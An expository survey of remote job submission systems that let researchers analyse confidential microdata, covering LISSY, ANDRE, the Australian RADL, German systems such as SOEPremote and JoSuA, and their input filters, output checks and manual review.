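# Remote job submission systems for confidential microdata, from LISSY onward

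## Confidential microdata and the ways researchers reach it

Remote job submission, or remote execution, lets researchers analyse confidential records without seeing them. The researcher writes a statistical program and sends it to the organisation that holds the data. A computer there runs the program on the real records, and software or staff check that the results do not identify anyone before the researcher receives a table or a set of regression coefficients. Statistical offices and data archives in Europe, North America and Australia have run such systems. The oldest is LISSY, which dates from the 1980s and belongs to the Luxembourg Income Study (LIS), an archive of household surveys from many countries.

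Microdata contain one record for each person, household or firm. One row of a household survey might hold a family's rent, wages, benefits, district and number of children. Published statistics add up such rows, and the totals are enough for many purposes, but some questions require the individual records. The National Research Council's *The Changed Landscape* (2005) gives the example of how a change in the age of eligibility for US Social Security would affect retirement decisions across occupations and regions. To answer this, a researcher has to relate several facts about the same person, for many thousands of people, and no set of published tables holds all the combinations.

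### Why removing names is not enough

A person can still be identified from the remaining columns of a file after an office deletes the names and addresses, which researchers do not need anyway. Most of the features that make a file vulnerable in this way also make it worth analysing. The National Research Council lists these vulnerable features as detailed geography, repeated interviews with the same people, outliers such as very high incomes, a large number of variables, and coverage of a whole population instead of a small sample.

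Anonymous records are usually re-identified by matching. Someone with a list of named people, such as a marketing database, looks for columns it shares with the anonymous file (age, district, occupation) and joins the two wherever only one record fits. A small sample gives some protection, because the snooper cannot tell whether the 54-year-old vet in the survey is the one on the list or another vet of the same age. A census does not give this protection. Such lists were already easy to find on the web in 2005, and data holders are still cautious. The data statement of *Factors associated with severe COVID-19 in immunocompromised subgroups in England*, published in June 2026, classes detailed patient records as potentially re-identifiable even when codes replace identities.

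However, statistical offices promise confidentiality to the people whose data they collect. The UK Office for National Statistics, as quoted in HDR UK's *Five Safe Framework*, assures the public that "you will never be identified, your private details will never become public". In the United States, a 2002 law covers data that federal agencies collect for statistics under a pledge of confidentiality. Without consent, agencies may not disclose these data in identifiable form for police investigations or any other purpose besides research. People who worry about confidentiality answer surveys less often, so an office that broke its promise would get fewer responses in its next round of data collection. In one survey cited by the National Research Council, fewer than half of the public thought they could trust the census pledge.

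Methods for giving researchers access to confidential microdata do not guarantee that nothing will ever be disclosed. In *DataSHIELD*, which describes open-source software for analysing health data remotely, Avraam, Wilson and colleagues (2025) accept that nobody can remove the risk entirely without severely limiting the data's usefulness. Their controls aim to make disclosure unlikely.

### What disclosure looks like

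Disclosure means learning something confidential about an identifiable person, household or firm from a released result. An ordinary table of averages can cause it even if no file leaks, as in this invented example for the working residents of a small district.

| Occupation | People | Mean annual income |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 12 | 40,000 |
| Farmers | 5 | 30,000 |
| Pharmacists | 2 | 70,000 |
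| Vets | 1 | 90,000 |
| All | 20 | 43,000 |

There is only one vet, so the mean income for vets is that person's income, and every neighbour knows who the vet is. The two pharmacists have little more protection. Their incomes total 140,000, so the one who earns 60,000 can work out that the other earns 80,000.

Deleting the vet's row does not hide the vet's income. Twenty people with a mean of 43,000 earn 860,000 in total, the three remaining groups account for 770,000, and the difference is 90,000. The office must also withhold either a second row or the total. Even then, a researcher might ask for the mean income of all twenty residents and, a few days later, for the mean of everyone except vets. Each answer looks harmless alone, but together they give the same 90,000. Statisticians call this complementary disclosure. Weinberg, Abowd and colleagues (2007) surveyed the systems then running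 in *Access Methods for United States Microdata* and knew of no comprehensive mechanism to prevent it.

### Five routes to the records

Data holders have developed several ways of letting researchers work on microdata. These differ in what the researcher can see and what leaves the data holder's premises.

| Route | What the researcher sees | What the researcher takes away |
|---|---|---|
| Public-use file | Records with coarse or altered detail | The whole file |
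| Licensed copy | More detailed records, on the researcher's own premises | A copy, under contract |
| Research data centre | Detailed records, at a supervised site | Checked results |
| Remote desktop | Detailed records, on a screen elsewhere | Checked results |
| Remote job submission | Documentation and perhaps a dummy file, no real records | Checked results |

The US Census Bureau pioneered public-use files in the 1960s. Since anyone may download such a file, the only way to protect confidentiality is to alter the data. The bureau replaces incomes above a ceiling with the ceiling, swaps values between records, adds noise and merges small areas into larger ones. Weinberg and colleagues report that agencies cut the detail further as computers made it easier to undo these measures. Agencies have hardly ever released microdata on firms as public-use files.

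A licence gives researchers more detailed data in exchange for obligations. The US National Center for Education Statistics names the individuals who may use the data, sets security requirements, and reserves the right to inspect without notice. Applicants for the version of the University of Michigan's long-running income survey that includes geographic codes had to supply a research plan, a data protection plan and a signed contract, a process that typically took a couple of months. Once a licence is granted, a copy of the data sits on the licensee's computer, and the data holder relies on the licensee to protect it.

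Researchers must travel to a research data centre to use the confidential microdata held there. A chapter of a European handbook on disclosure control, sdcTools' *Remote access issues*, describes a room with, ideally, no internet connection or email, no removable drives, constant supervision, and staff who check every result before it leaves. The Census Bureau had nine such centres in 2007. It swore researchers in as temporary staff, liable to a fine of up to $250,000 and five years in prison for a breach, and accepted only projects with some benefit to the bureau itself. A typical academic fee was $15,000 a year. The complaint sdcTools lists first is the journey, which researchers consider a serious problem even in a country as small as the Netherlands.

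Denmark, Sweden and the Netherlands spared researchers the trip to a data centre by moving to remote desktops. The researcher logs in from the office and works as if in the data centre, while only images of the screen cross the network. The researcher cannot copy data from the window to the local disk, but the software cannot prevent them from taking notes or photographing the screen.

Remote job submission also closes that gap, but researchers cannot see the data they are analysing. Hiding the data is seldom the only protection. Weinberg and colleagues found that the files behind such systems usually had more detail than a public-use file but less than a data centre would offer, so the holder had edited the data as well as restricting the programs researchers could run.

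These routes can overlap. OpenSAFELY, a platform that covers the primary-care records of more than 99% of England's population, gives researchers a remote desktop where they can view their results but not the underlying records (Nab, Schaffer and colleagues, *OpenSAFELY*, 2024). A data holder can also offer two routes at once. According to ADR UK's *Luxembourg Income Study joins the SafePod Network* (2025), accredited researchers in Britain can now also reach the LIS data through a network of secure rooms.

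### The parts of a job server

A job passes through several stages before the researcher receives the result. The stages below are in their usual order, though not every system has all of them.

Researchers need a login to use a remote job submission system. LIS registers users for a year at a time, and the US National Center for Health Statistics required an approved proposal before it opened an account. The password keeps out unregistered users and links each submitted program to a person who has signed an agreement.

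An input filter then checks the program before it runs. Its main target is the listing command, which prints individual records. sdcTools adds a less obvious target, regression residuals. A residual is the gap between a person's actual value and the value the regression predicts, so anyone who has both the prediction and the residual can add them to recover the actual value. Some systems reject a program that contains a forbidden command, but the health statistics centre's server modified or suppressed the command and then ran the program.

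Programs run in batch, from start to finish without interactive input. IHSN's *Alternatives to microdata sharing* describes an arrangement in which staff at the data holder start each job. At LIS, software starts the jobs, and results usually come back within minutes.

The output filter then checks the program's results. The simplest rule is a minimum cell size. By default, DataSHIELD does not return a table of counts if any cell represents fewer than three observations, which would have blocked the counts for both the vet and the pharmacists in the example above. Systems handle tables that break the rules in different ways. In 2007 the health statistics centre blanked out cells and rows, while the Census Bureau's query system withheld the entire table.

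Output that the filters hold back goes to manual review, and some offices review all output manually. The work is slow and much of it is wasted, because a researcher may try a dozen models before settling on one and the reviewer cannot know in advance which one will matter. The research data centres of German official statistics still do most of their checking by hand. They concede that this is inefficient and that people make mistakes. According to sdcTools, they defend it on the grounds that an automated system blocks certain procedures outright, whereas a member of staff can look at the actual result and decide how much of it is safe to release. To speed up the review, they require researchers to supply the number of cases behind every result and, for sums in business or tax data, the two largest individual values, so that the reviewer can see whether one firm accounts for most of the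 total.

The server also logs who requested what. The log doesn't block any request at the time, but staff can later review a series of requests, find a pair like the Monday and Thursday averages, and tighten the rules. OpenSAFELY also publishes its log, so outsiders can read every query researchers have run against the patient database.

Before any step in this sequence, the researcher tests code on a dummy file, an artificial or heavily altered file with the same structure as the real one. Otherwise, finding even a missing comma would mean submitting a job to the server and waiting for the result. LIS offers sample files for download and warns users not to draw substantive conclusions from them. OpenSAFELY generates dummy data from the researcher's own query.

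### Deny lists and allow lists

An input filter needs a rule for telling acceptable commands from unacceptable ones, and there are two ways to write it.

LISSY uses a deny list, which forbids certain commands and allows all others. For example, LIS tells users to keep `list`, a command in the statistics package Stata that prints records one after another, out of their jobs. Most statistical commands remain available.

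An allow list names the permitted commands and blocks all others. DataSHIELD users work in R, another statistics package, but the server accepts only permitted functions instead of ordinary R commands. One such function is `ds.table`, which builds a table of counts and returns it only if the cells are large enough. There is no counterpart to R's `print`.

Deny lists and allow lists differ in how they treat commands that nobody considered when writing them. If a new release of the package adds another way of printing records, a deny list will let it through until somebody notices and adds it. An allow list will block it from the first day, along with every harmless new method in the same release, and researchers who need one of those methods must wait for a programmer to write a safe version.

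### The Five Safes

Filters are only part of what protects the data, and many data holders describe the whole with a framework called the Five Safes. It began at the UK Office for National Statistics in 2003 with four elements and had gained the fifth, safe data, by 2008 (Green and Ritchie 2023, *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework*). Data holders use it to judge whether the use of the data is appropriate (safe projects), whether the users can be trusted (safe people), whether the facility limits misuse and mistakes (safe settings), and whether there is a disclosure risk in the data themselves (safe data) or in the results (safe outputs). The answers are matters of degree, and strictness on one element can make up for leniency on another. For job servers, it is useful to distinguish controls on people, such as contracts, training and penalties, from controls on operations,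 such as an input filter that blocks the `list` command for every user. Data managers disagree about how far trust in controls on people can replace controls on operations.

### A similar problem with model weights

An AI laboratory that wants outside scientists to study its models faces a similar difficulty. A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights, the numbers set during training, saved at one point in that training. Researchers who want to know how a model works internally need to run their own code on a checkpoint, but a laboratory that hands over the file can no longer control who has it. The statistical offices' methods may not carry over. Green and Ritchie limit their account to research uses such as statistical analysis and exclude AI modelling because it presents different challenges. The question is whether a laboratory could accept outside programs, restrict what they do with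 a checkpoint and return only checked results, while still letting researchers do their work.

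## How the LISSY system filters a job

LIS recodes the surveys it collects so that terms such as income and household mean the same thing in each. A researcher can then compare poverty in Sweden and Canada without first reconciling two sets of definitions. The recoded files are useful only if people outside Luxembourg can analyse them, but much of the data came on condition that nobody redistribute or copy it. *User Services and Data Management in the Luxembourg Income Study* (Coder 2000) gives this condition as the reason for remote access.

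Remote job submission met two concerns that countries had about sharing their data. Smeeding (2002), in *The LIS/LES Project*, names Japan, Sweden and Finland as examples of countries concerned about data protection, and Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom as examples of countries that sold their national data to recover costs. A free copy in a foreign archive would have undercut those sales.

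Timothy Smeeding, LIS's first director, recalls that in the early 1980s only a handful of countries routinely gave even their own university researchers access to household income records. By his account, LIS settled in Luxembourg largely because the country had the strictest confidentiality laws in the OECD, and the countries that supplied data wanted an assurance that LIS would not distribute the data directly to anyone abroad. But researchers would have had to travel to Luxembourg to use the data, and Smeeding did not expect many to do so regularly.

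National offices still had to send their data to Luxembourg, and some countries did not allow even that. In 1994 LIS's staff began a parallel collection of labour force surveys, the Luxembourg Employment Study. These surveys had large samples and detailed information about each person's job, and several countries did not let theirs leave the country. By early 2002 the employment study covered 16 countries and the income study 26, although the employment study was also much younger.

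### From diskettes to LISSY 10.0

Rowland (2003), in *An Examination of Monitored, Remote Microdata Access Systems*, compared nine systems in Europe, North America and Australia. Rowland dates LISSY's first jobs to 1983, when users sent programs on diskette, and its first email jobs to 1987. Smeeding does not mention diskettes. He says the project began in 1983 and the remote access system followed in 1987, after which researchers around the world began to use LIS. Because both accounts date the network service to 1987, and Smeeding ran the project, 1987 is the firmer date for LISSY as a remote system. If LIS did accept diskettes before then, they probably came by post.

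In 1987, email travelled over the European Academic Research Network (EARN), which was linked to the American network BITNET. Rainwater and Smeeding (1988) wrote in *The Luxembourg Income Study* that about 588 universities could reach centrally stored data this way. LISSY moved to internet email with its fourth version and later gained a web interface, which at first required a Java application.

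Users could choose between SAS, SPSS and Stata until 16 December 2015, when LIS added R (*A fourth statistical package now offered*, LIS 2015). At the end of May 2020, LIS replaced the Java application with a version that ran entirely in a web browser and could return graphs as well as text (LIS 2020).

LISSY 10.0 followed on 27 November 2025. LIS (2025) announced upgrades from Stata 16.1 to 19 and from R 4.0.5 to 4.4.2, along with an internal redesign to handle more jobs and share capacity among users. Users can now stop a running job and log out with a button. A new status icon, "Manual Review", appears when LISSY sets a job aside because its output might contain microdata. The announcement mentions no change to the rules about what a program may do.

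### The Post Office

The program at the centre of LISSY was called the Post Office. Schouten and Cigrang (2003) described its work step by step in *Remote access systems for statistical analysis of microdata*, and Rowland quotes the description at length. Most of it still matches the instructions LIS gives users.

The Post Office first collects a job from the mail server and identifies the sender. An emailed job starts with a four-line header that gives the user name, password, statistics package and database. According to LIS's *How to* page for email users, LISSY does not run a job with a faulty header and sends an error message to the address the job came from. Results go only to the address the user registered with LIS, so a thief who emailed a job from another address with a stolen password would not receive them. The web interface offers less protection against a stolen password, because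 it displays the results on the screen to anyone who logs in.

According to Schouten and Cigrang, the input filter then checks the program for illegal commands, forbidden sequences of commands or variables, and other forbidden combinations. For example, a rule might let a program use district or detailed occupation but not both in the same table. LIS publishes the forbidden commands but not the forbidden combinations.

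If the program passes, the Post Office sends it to one of several computers that run jobs in batch. According to LIS's *Job Submission* page, each data file has a short alias made up of a country code, a year and a letter, so `lu10h` is the household file for Luxembourg in 2010. A Stata user writes `use $lu10h`, and LISSY replaces the alias with the file's location. R users load the file with a special function, `read.LIS`.

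The Post Office then checks the size and content of the output. It emails acceptable results to the user and queues suspicious ones for manual review. It also keeps the databases the system needs, including usage logs, but it does not automatically compare a user's successive outputs.

In 2003, when a program failed the first check, the Post Office returned the job to its sender with a message explaining the violation. LISSY now moves a suspicious job to a secure area, sends the message "set for review", and leaves the decision to staff. The older arrangement was quicker for honest users who had made a mistake, but it would also have let dishonest users find the filter's limits by trial and error.

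### The published deny list

LIS tells users to leave the following out of their jobs.

| Package | Command or option | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| SAS | `print` | Prints the records in a dataset |
| SAS | `NOXWAIT`, `NOXSYNC` | Control how SAS behaves while it runs an operating-system command |
| SPSS | `print` | Prints the values of chosen variables for each record |
| Stata | `list` | Prints the values of variables, record by record |
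| Stata | `type` | Displays the contents of a file |
| Stata | `dir`, `ls` | Show the names of the files in a folder |
| Stata | `pwd`, `cd` | Show or change the current folder |
| Stata | `erase`, `rm` | Delete a file |
| Stata | `rmdir` | Deletes a folder |

Only three of the entries are listing commands: `print` in SAS, `print` in SPSS and `list` in Stata. They are the obvious way to see individual records, and many researchers habitually use them to check that a new variable was created correctly.

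All the other entries concern files or the operating system. A program that can list folders and move between them can find out what else is on the server. It can use `type` to display a text file, which might contain records the program wrote earlier. Deleting files could damage the archive or another user's work. The two SAS options matter only to a program that passes commands to the operating system. Such commands run outside the statistics package, so a filter that looks for SAS procedures may not recognise what they do.

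The published list probably leaves out some of what the filter looks for. LIS tells users to avoid the listed commands and, more broadly, any syntax that could print variables, whatever the language. The list also omits the sequences and combinations that Schouten and Cigrang mention. LISSY may therefore reject a job that contains none of the listed commands.

The Stata part of the list has also contained the same nine commands since LISSY ran Stata 16.1, three major releases before the present one, so it omits any printing command added to Stata since then. LIS may have checked the new releases and found nothing to add, or it may have updated the filter without updating the advice.

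### Frequencies and long listings

A program can print individual values without using a listing command. The most common way, which LIS explicitly forbids, is to request the frequencies of a continuous variable. A frequency table shows each value that occurs and the number of people who have it. For a variable with a few categories, such as marital status, this is an ordinary summary. But few people earn exactly the same wage. If 3,000 workers report 2,900 different wages, the table has 2,900 rows, and at least 2,800 of them describe one person each. The result is a list of individual wages sorted by size. It lacks the file's other columns, but anyone who knows who earns the most in a small sample can read that person's wage from the last row.

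Long output is a sign that a job has listed individual records or tabulated a variable with many distinct values. A listing needs at least one line per record and a frequency table one line per distinct value, whereas regression results take up about the same space for 500 people as for 50,000. A filter can therefore catch many listings by measuring the length of the output. According to LIS, excessive length is the most common reason LISSY holds back output.

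Length is a crude measure, though. It causes false alarms at LIS in particular because the archive is meant for comparing countries, and a harmless table run for thirty countries and several years produces a very long listing. LIS advises users with such jobs to split the program into several shorter jobs, combine fewer datasets in each, and switch off routine messages, for example with Stata's `nolog` option, which hides the intermediate steps of an estimation. A length check can also miss confidential records, since those of five people take up only a few lines. The input filter or the check on output content has to stop these short listings, and LIS does not publish what the content check looks for.

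### R and graphs

R is hard to filter with a list of forbidden words. In Stata a user must give a command such as `list` to see the records, but in R a dataset's name on a line by itself prints the dataset. A filter cannot forbid the name, because every analysis needs it. LIS names no forbidden R commands, but it has changed how R programs produce output on LISSY, citing its security procedures. The general ban on printing individual records also applies to R.

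Graphs are also difficult to check because LISSY returns them as image files, and a text search can examine the program that draws a graph but not the picture itself. LIS's R example plots wages against years of education for people in the 2010 Luxembourg file, with one dot per person and a regression line. Nobody could read an exact wage from the picture, but a very high one would stand out, and a high earner with an unusual amount of schooling might not be hard to identify. LIS does not describe how it checks images.

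### Two jobs in Stata

The following program, which uses variable names from LIS's examples, estimates how wages (`pi11`) vary with years of education (`edyrs`).

```
use $lu10p, clear
regress pi11 edyrs
```

The user logs in and pastes the job into the web interface. The input filter finds nothing in it from the deny list, so LISSY opens the 2010 file of individuals in Luxembourg and Stata runs the regression. The output is a table with the estimated wage difference for each extra year of education, a margin of error and the number of people in the sample. LISSY returns the table because it is well within any plausible length limit and contains no individual values.

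Suppose the same researcher wonders whether some of the wages are errors and wants to look at the first twenty records.

```
use $lu10p, clear
list age edyrs pi11 in 1/20
```

The word `list` triggers the filter. LISSY moves the job to the secure area, and the researcher gets the message "set for review" instead of twenty ages and wages. LIS asks users not to send the job again while they wait. A staff member will see at once that the program would print individual records, and the researcher will have to find another way to check for errors.

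A program can use `list` without printing individual records. For example, Stata's `collapse` command can replace the records in memory with the average wage for each level of education, so that a `list` command on the next line prints perhaps twenty averages. By LIS's published rule, the job still goes to review, because the filter checks the command rather than its output. The researcher could get the same averages from `tabstat pi11, by(edyrs)`, which contains no forbidden word. If only one person in the sample had 23 years of education, both programs would print that person's wage, but only the one with `list` would break the published rule.

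Researchers can avoid some of these delays by testing programs on dummy files first. LIS's sample files contain a random selection of households from two of its datasets, in artificial form, and users may list those records as often as they like on their own computers. Since June 2025, an add-on package for R has included sample data, which, according to LIS's *Major Update* announcement, lets users develop and test a whole analysis before they submit anything. But a dummy file will not reveal an odd wage in the real Luxembourg file, which the researcher in the second example was looking for.

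Researchers need advance permission to combine LIS data with a file of their own. In 2003 Rowland reported that LIS did not accept users' files at all. Now users send the file to LIS staff, who check it against their security standards before explaining how to use it. Without this check, a user could bring in a list of named people and match it to the records.

### Manual review and the rule about conduct

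Besides filtering jobs, LIS tells users not to try to view, examine or print the record of any person or household, and warns that a breach can end their access. The rule covers attempts, so a user breaks it whether or not the filter stops them. The risk of losing access probably deters researchers whose work depends on the data, but it is less likely to deter someone using a stolen account or a user who no longer needs LIS.

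The warning is about deliberate prying, but the filter also catches innocent uses of the same commands. A new user might type `list` to check a merged file, which is the same command a snooper might use to find a neighbour. Manual review lets LIS treat these cases differently, because staff can read the whole program, see what the user was trying to do, and release output that turns out to be harmless. LIS says only that a review may take some time, and does not publish the criteria that reviewers apply.

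There are also no published figures on how well the filter works. LIS does not report how many jobs are held for review, how many of those prove harmless, or whether anyone has ever received individual records by mistake. Such mistakes would be hard to count, because a leak that neither the filter nor the staff recognised would look like an ordinary successful job in the log. Smeeding recommended LIS to statistical offices as a way of giving access with "no risk" to respondents' confidentiality, but he was describing what the system was built to do and reported no test in which somebody had tried to get records out.

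### Other archives that adopted LISSY

LISSY was separate enough from the income data for other organisations to use it. By 2003, according to Rowland, it served the Luxembourg Employment Study; a project of Eurostat and the London School of Economics for access to European data; and DIW Berlin, the research institute that runs Germany's long-standing household panel, the SOEP. The SOEP Group's *Job submission instructions for the SOEPremote System at DIW Berlin* (2013) still had LISSY's four-line header, `$` aliases, ban on frequencies of continuous variables and review of long listings. DIW was more specific than LIS about timing and told users to expect a decision within two working days. If the output contained confidential data, the user received nothing. SOEPremote discarded exceptionally long output without review.

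DIW's deny list was much longer, with 23 Stata commands to LIS's nine. Only four commands (`list`, `type`, `cd` and `dir`) appear on both. DIW banned `shell` and `!`, which pass commands to the operating system and are missing from LIS's published Stata list. It also banned `do`, which runs a program stored in another file that the input filter would not have read. Several other entries, such as `net`, `ssc` and `webuse`, fetch data or software from the internet.

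The ban on `ssc` and `net` also partly solved the problem of new commands. Stata users write and share too many add-on packages for any deny list to stay current. SOEPremote users could not install packages themselves. DIW had already installed the official ones in common use and would add others on request where possible. It therefore had, in effect, an allow list for add-ons within a system that otherwise used a deny list.

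DIW also replaced `drop` and `keep`, two ordinary commands that researchers use to cut a dataset down to the people they want to study. They are usually harmless, but a user could keep a single person and then request the average income. SOEPremote users had to write `soepdrop` and `soepkeep` instead, which worked the same way but checked whether at least three cases would remain. DIW could thus block the dangerous use without banning the operation altogether. This left a gap, however, because Stata lets users attach a condition to most commands. A user could request the average income of people who meet a very narrow description without using `soepkeep`, and DIW's instructions do not mention a minimum number of cases for that.

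## Statistical offices that accept programs and ban commands

About a decade after LIS began taking jobs by email, national statistical offices opened their own job servers. Like LISSY, these servers let researchers write ordinary programs in packages such as SAS, SPSS or Stata. The offices differed in what they forbade. One rejected any program containing a suspect word, another let users download a few records, and several left the decision to staff.

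### ANDRE and its list of words

The US National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) opened Analytic Data Research by Email (ANDRE) in April 1998. *NCHS Research Data Center* (Gambhir and Harris 2003) describes a system that ran day and night without staff. An approved researcher emailed a SAS program and received the output at an address NCHS had accepted as secure. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Restricted Access Procedures* adds that staff first built each researcher a dummy file.

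NCHS chose SAS because it was widely used and its structure was regular enough for software to scan. It later also accepted SUDAAN, a package for survey data. Researchers who wanted Stata or SPSS had to travel to the data centre.

A copy of NCHS's *Disallowed SAS Functions, Statements and Procedures* archived in 2008 has more than thirty entries, compared with three on LIS's published list for SAS.

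| Word or symbol | What it does in SAS |
|---|---|
| `print`, `list` | Show individual records |
| `put`, `file` | Write chosen values to the log or to a file |
| `firstobs`, `obs` | Set the first and last record that SAS reads |
| `first.`, `last.` | Mark the first and last record in each group |
| `tabulate`, `report` | Produce tables in a layout of the user's own design |
| `nofreq`, `nocum` | Leave the counts or running totals out of a table |
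| `iml` | Opens a language for matrix calculations |
| `&`, `%` | Introduce macros |

ANDRE rejected any program that contained an entry from the list and prompted the user to correct and resubmit it. NCHS made no exceptions because the system was automatic.

Many entries on the deny list do not print anything. `firstobs` and `obs` let users test a program on part of a file, but a program that sets both to 57 reads only the 57th record, and the "average" income it calculates is one person's income. Part of the list, including the ban on `nofreq`, was there to keep ANDRE's output filter working. The filter hid results based on too few people, and it could not check a table without counts. The Federal Committee gives both the risk of disclosure and output too unstructured for software to check as reasons for disabling a function.

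Users could have evaded the input filter with macros. A macro stores a piece of text under a name and inserts it wherever the name appears. If a user stored `pri` under the name `a`, SAS would turn `proc &a.nt` into `proc print` when it ran the program, but the filter would not have found the word `print`. Banning the two symbols that mark macros in SAS prevented this, but it also stopped researchers from using macros to repeat an analysis for many variables.

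NCHS's *Operational Procedures for Use of the Research Data Center* (2004), a notice that invited public comment, listed the disallowed functions.

### Commands that ANDRE rewrote, and a log it had to clean

ANDRE rewrote some risky commands instead of rejecting them. By default, the SAS procedure `means` prints a variable's smallest and largest values, each of which is usually one person's value. ANDRE changed the command in the user's program to `PROC MEANS n mean std`, which prints only the number of people, the mean and the standard deviation.

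The log, in which SAS records what a program did, was a less obvious danger. Gambhir and Harris show a program that analyses the 1995 National Survey of Family Growth and mistakenly compares a number with the letters "ab". For each of the first 20 records, SAS reported the error by copying the whole record, more than 13,000 characters, into the log, followed by the values of the variables in use. ANDRE deleted the records from the log and kept the line that located the mistake. The input filter could not have prevented this, because the program contained no listing command.

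### ANDRE's output filter

After a program ran, ANDRE removed any line of averages based on too small a sample. It also edited the output of `univariate`, a procedure that describes how a variable is distributed and prints its five lowest and five highest values with their record numbers. Gambhir and Harris show one such output before and after editing. The edited version omits the list of ten extreme values, but the lowest and highest still appear further up, as the minimum and maximum in a table of percentiles. ANDRE removed the minimum and maximum from `means` but, at least in this example, left them in `univariate`.

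Frequency tables needed more care because readers could use the running totals to work out hidden counts. In one sample, the running total is 6,486 before two hidden rows, and the next visible row has 5 people and a running total of 6,500. The hidden rows must contain 9 people in total. If ANDRE had hidden only one row, the same subtraction would have given its exact count, so it always hid at least two rows together.

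In two-way tables, ANDRE kept the row and column totals and hid enough cells that no row or column had only one hidden cell. The next table is a condensed version of a sample that appears to cross family relationship with family size.

| Relationship code | Size 2 | Size 8 | All other sizes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94 | 19 | 2,093 | 2,206 |
| 4 | hidden | hidden | 93 | 104 |
| 6 | hidden | hidden | 53 | 56 |
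| Total | 95 | 32 | 2,239 | 2,366 |

The column for size 2 adds up to 95, with 94 people in the first row, so one of the two hidden cells below must be 1 and the other 0. Given the totals, the remaining cells must be 10 and 3 if the 1 belongs to code 4, or 11 and 2 if it belongs to code 6. Although the filter worked as specified, only two tables are possible, and both have a cell of one person.

ANDRE's minimum cell size later rose. The 2003 samples show rows of five people, but by April 2009 the system hid any cell with five or fewer, according to NCHS's *Remote Access*.

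NCHS staff also reviewed a random share of the jobs, despite the claim that ANDRE ran without them. If they found a problem, they withheld the output and changed the system to prevent it from happening again. The Federal Committee also mentions that returning results depended on "staff availability".

### Thirty records from Australia

The Australian Bureau of Statistics released the first version of its Remote Access Data Laboratory (RADL) in April 2003. It let users look at individual records and download up to 30 of them, which ANDRE's list was meant to prevent.

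The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Access to ABS Microdata* (2003) explains that the bureau worried users might identify people by recognising someone unusual or by matching the file to a list of names. To prevent recognition, the bureau edited the data before anyone could use them, for example by merging categories, swapping information between records and changing a few values at random. Because large-scale matching requires many records, the bureau kept all but a small part of the file on its own computers.

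Australian law also allowed this. It forbade the bureau to release records in a way "likely" to enable identification, and the bureau's legal advice was that it did not have to guard against remote possibilities. The bureau could also assume that users would keep the undertakings they had signed, which prohibited matching. A breach carried a fine of up to $5,000, two years in prison, or both. Users had to secure any output that showed records.

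Software enforced the limit on records and a second limit on the volume of other output. Staff had to clear anything above the second limit. The bureau kept every job with its output and audited a proportion of them. These controls were looser than those at NCHS, where no record was supposed to leave, but the bureau had already altered the data it gave access to.

It is less clear which commands RADL accepted. The annual report names none and says only that the bureau limited users' code as far as the automatic checks required, which resembles NCHS's reason for banning `nofreq`. Tam's *On-line Access of Micro-Data at the Australian Bureau of Statistics* (2011) refers to an approved set of commands in SAS, SPSS or Stata. That sounds like an allow list, but if the list was long, researchers could have had much the same choice as under a short deny list. Stata may have been added later, since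 the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Census Update* (2005) names only SAS and SPSS.

### Checking by staff in Canada, and a Dutch pilot

Statistics Canada used to accept programs by email and have its staff do the checking. Its present system is automated. According to Statistics Canada's *System limitations*, it replaces every count of observations in the SAS log with a row of x's and does not let users group people by a variable with more than 500 distinct values. In a large file, the second rule prevents users from producing a frequency table of exact incomes.

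In 2002 Statistics Netherlands ran a pilot that accepted all SPSS commands but forbade extracts of records. This rule is fairer to researchers than a deny list, because it does not block harmless uses of a listing command. But it is harder to enforce, because a check has to detect confidential records in any form.

### German rules for writing programs

Germany's federal and state statistical offices set up their research data centres in 2001. Researchers can visit the centres or use controlled remote processing, in which they send in programs, and staff run them and check the results. The offices regulate how researchers write their programs so that staff can follow them, but they do not block any commands automatically.

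According to sdcTools, researchers must comment every step, state file locations only once, at the top, and keep the log on throughout. They must also separate the results they want released from those meant only for the reviewer. The offices publish sample programs in several languages showing how to do this.

One of the German rules deals with complementary disclosure, such as the two means that together revealed the vet's income. Anyone who requests results for the whole population and for part of it must also produce results for the rest, including the number of people. In the vet's case, the reviewer would see that the rest was one person and could withhold one of the two means. ANDRE checked for this kind of disclosure within a table, while the German rule also covers separate results if the researcher obeys it.

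Because graphs are hard to check, the offices require researchers to save them in a format that does not contain the underlying numbers, and to supply a separate table of the plotted values and the number of people behind each value. The reviewer can then check the table instead of the graph.

Schiller, Eberle and colleagues (2017), in *Standards des sicheren Datenzugangs in den Sozial- und Wirtschaftswissenschaften*, describe a similar service at the German pension insurance. In 2016 the service accepted SPSS and Stata. Staff checked all results, but users saw error messages immediately and unchecked, so they could learn of a mistake such as a misspelt variable without waiting. Showing unchecked error messages is safe only if the package does not copy records into them, and on ANDRE, SAS did copy them.

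The same survey shows that data holders could adjust LISSY's checks. SOEPremote could set them separately for each user, and the strictest setting sent every program and output to manual review. New users needed more checking than experienced ones.

### Two kinds of output in JoSuA

The Institute for Employment Research (IAB), the research arm of Germany's federal employment agency, holds records that employers must supply for social security. Until 2015, its staff ran most submitted programs by hand and emailed the checked results. That April, the institute introduced JoSuA, the Job Submission Application, which runs Stata programs that researchers upload through a website.

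Researchers never publish most of the output they produce, so JoSuA spares staff from checking all of it by hand. Researchers choose between two modes when they upload a program.

In "Internal Use" mode, a script checks the output and deletes results based on too few cases. The remaining results appear on the JoSuA website as soon as the program finishes, but only as images that cannot be downloaded, and only project members with their own JoSuA login may view them. A watermark reminds them that their contract forbids copying down figures or taking screenshots. In "Presentation / Publication" mode, staff check the output and release a file. Once a researcher uploads a job in this mode, the earlier internal results are no longer visible.

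According to Schiller and colleagues, researchers sent 85% of their jobs in the internal mode. For these jobs, the institute relies on the script to remove dangerous results and on the contract to stop researchers from sharing the rest. A researcher could photograph the screen, as on a remote desktop, but would capture only results that have passed the script.

### Morpheus

In 2011 Höninger, a statistician at the state statistical office of Berlin and Brandenburg, proposed in *Morpheus* a system with no restrictions on commands. The office would put an anonymised copy of each file on the server, and researchers could do whatever they liked with it, including look at the records. The copy had to have the same number of records and the same categories as the original, so the office could swap values, add noise or substitute estimates, but it could not merge small groups.

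Researchers often distrust anonymised data because they cannot tell how much the changes have affected their results. To show them, the Morpheus server would have run each command on both the anonymised copy and the original, keeping the true result hidden. The researcher would have seen the result from the copy and, on a grey line below it, a measure of its distance from the true one. If income in the copy rose by 10%, with a distance of at most 2 percentage points, the researcher could be sure that income had really risen. If the distance were 20 points, the researcher could not use the copy to tell whether it had.

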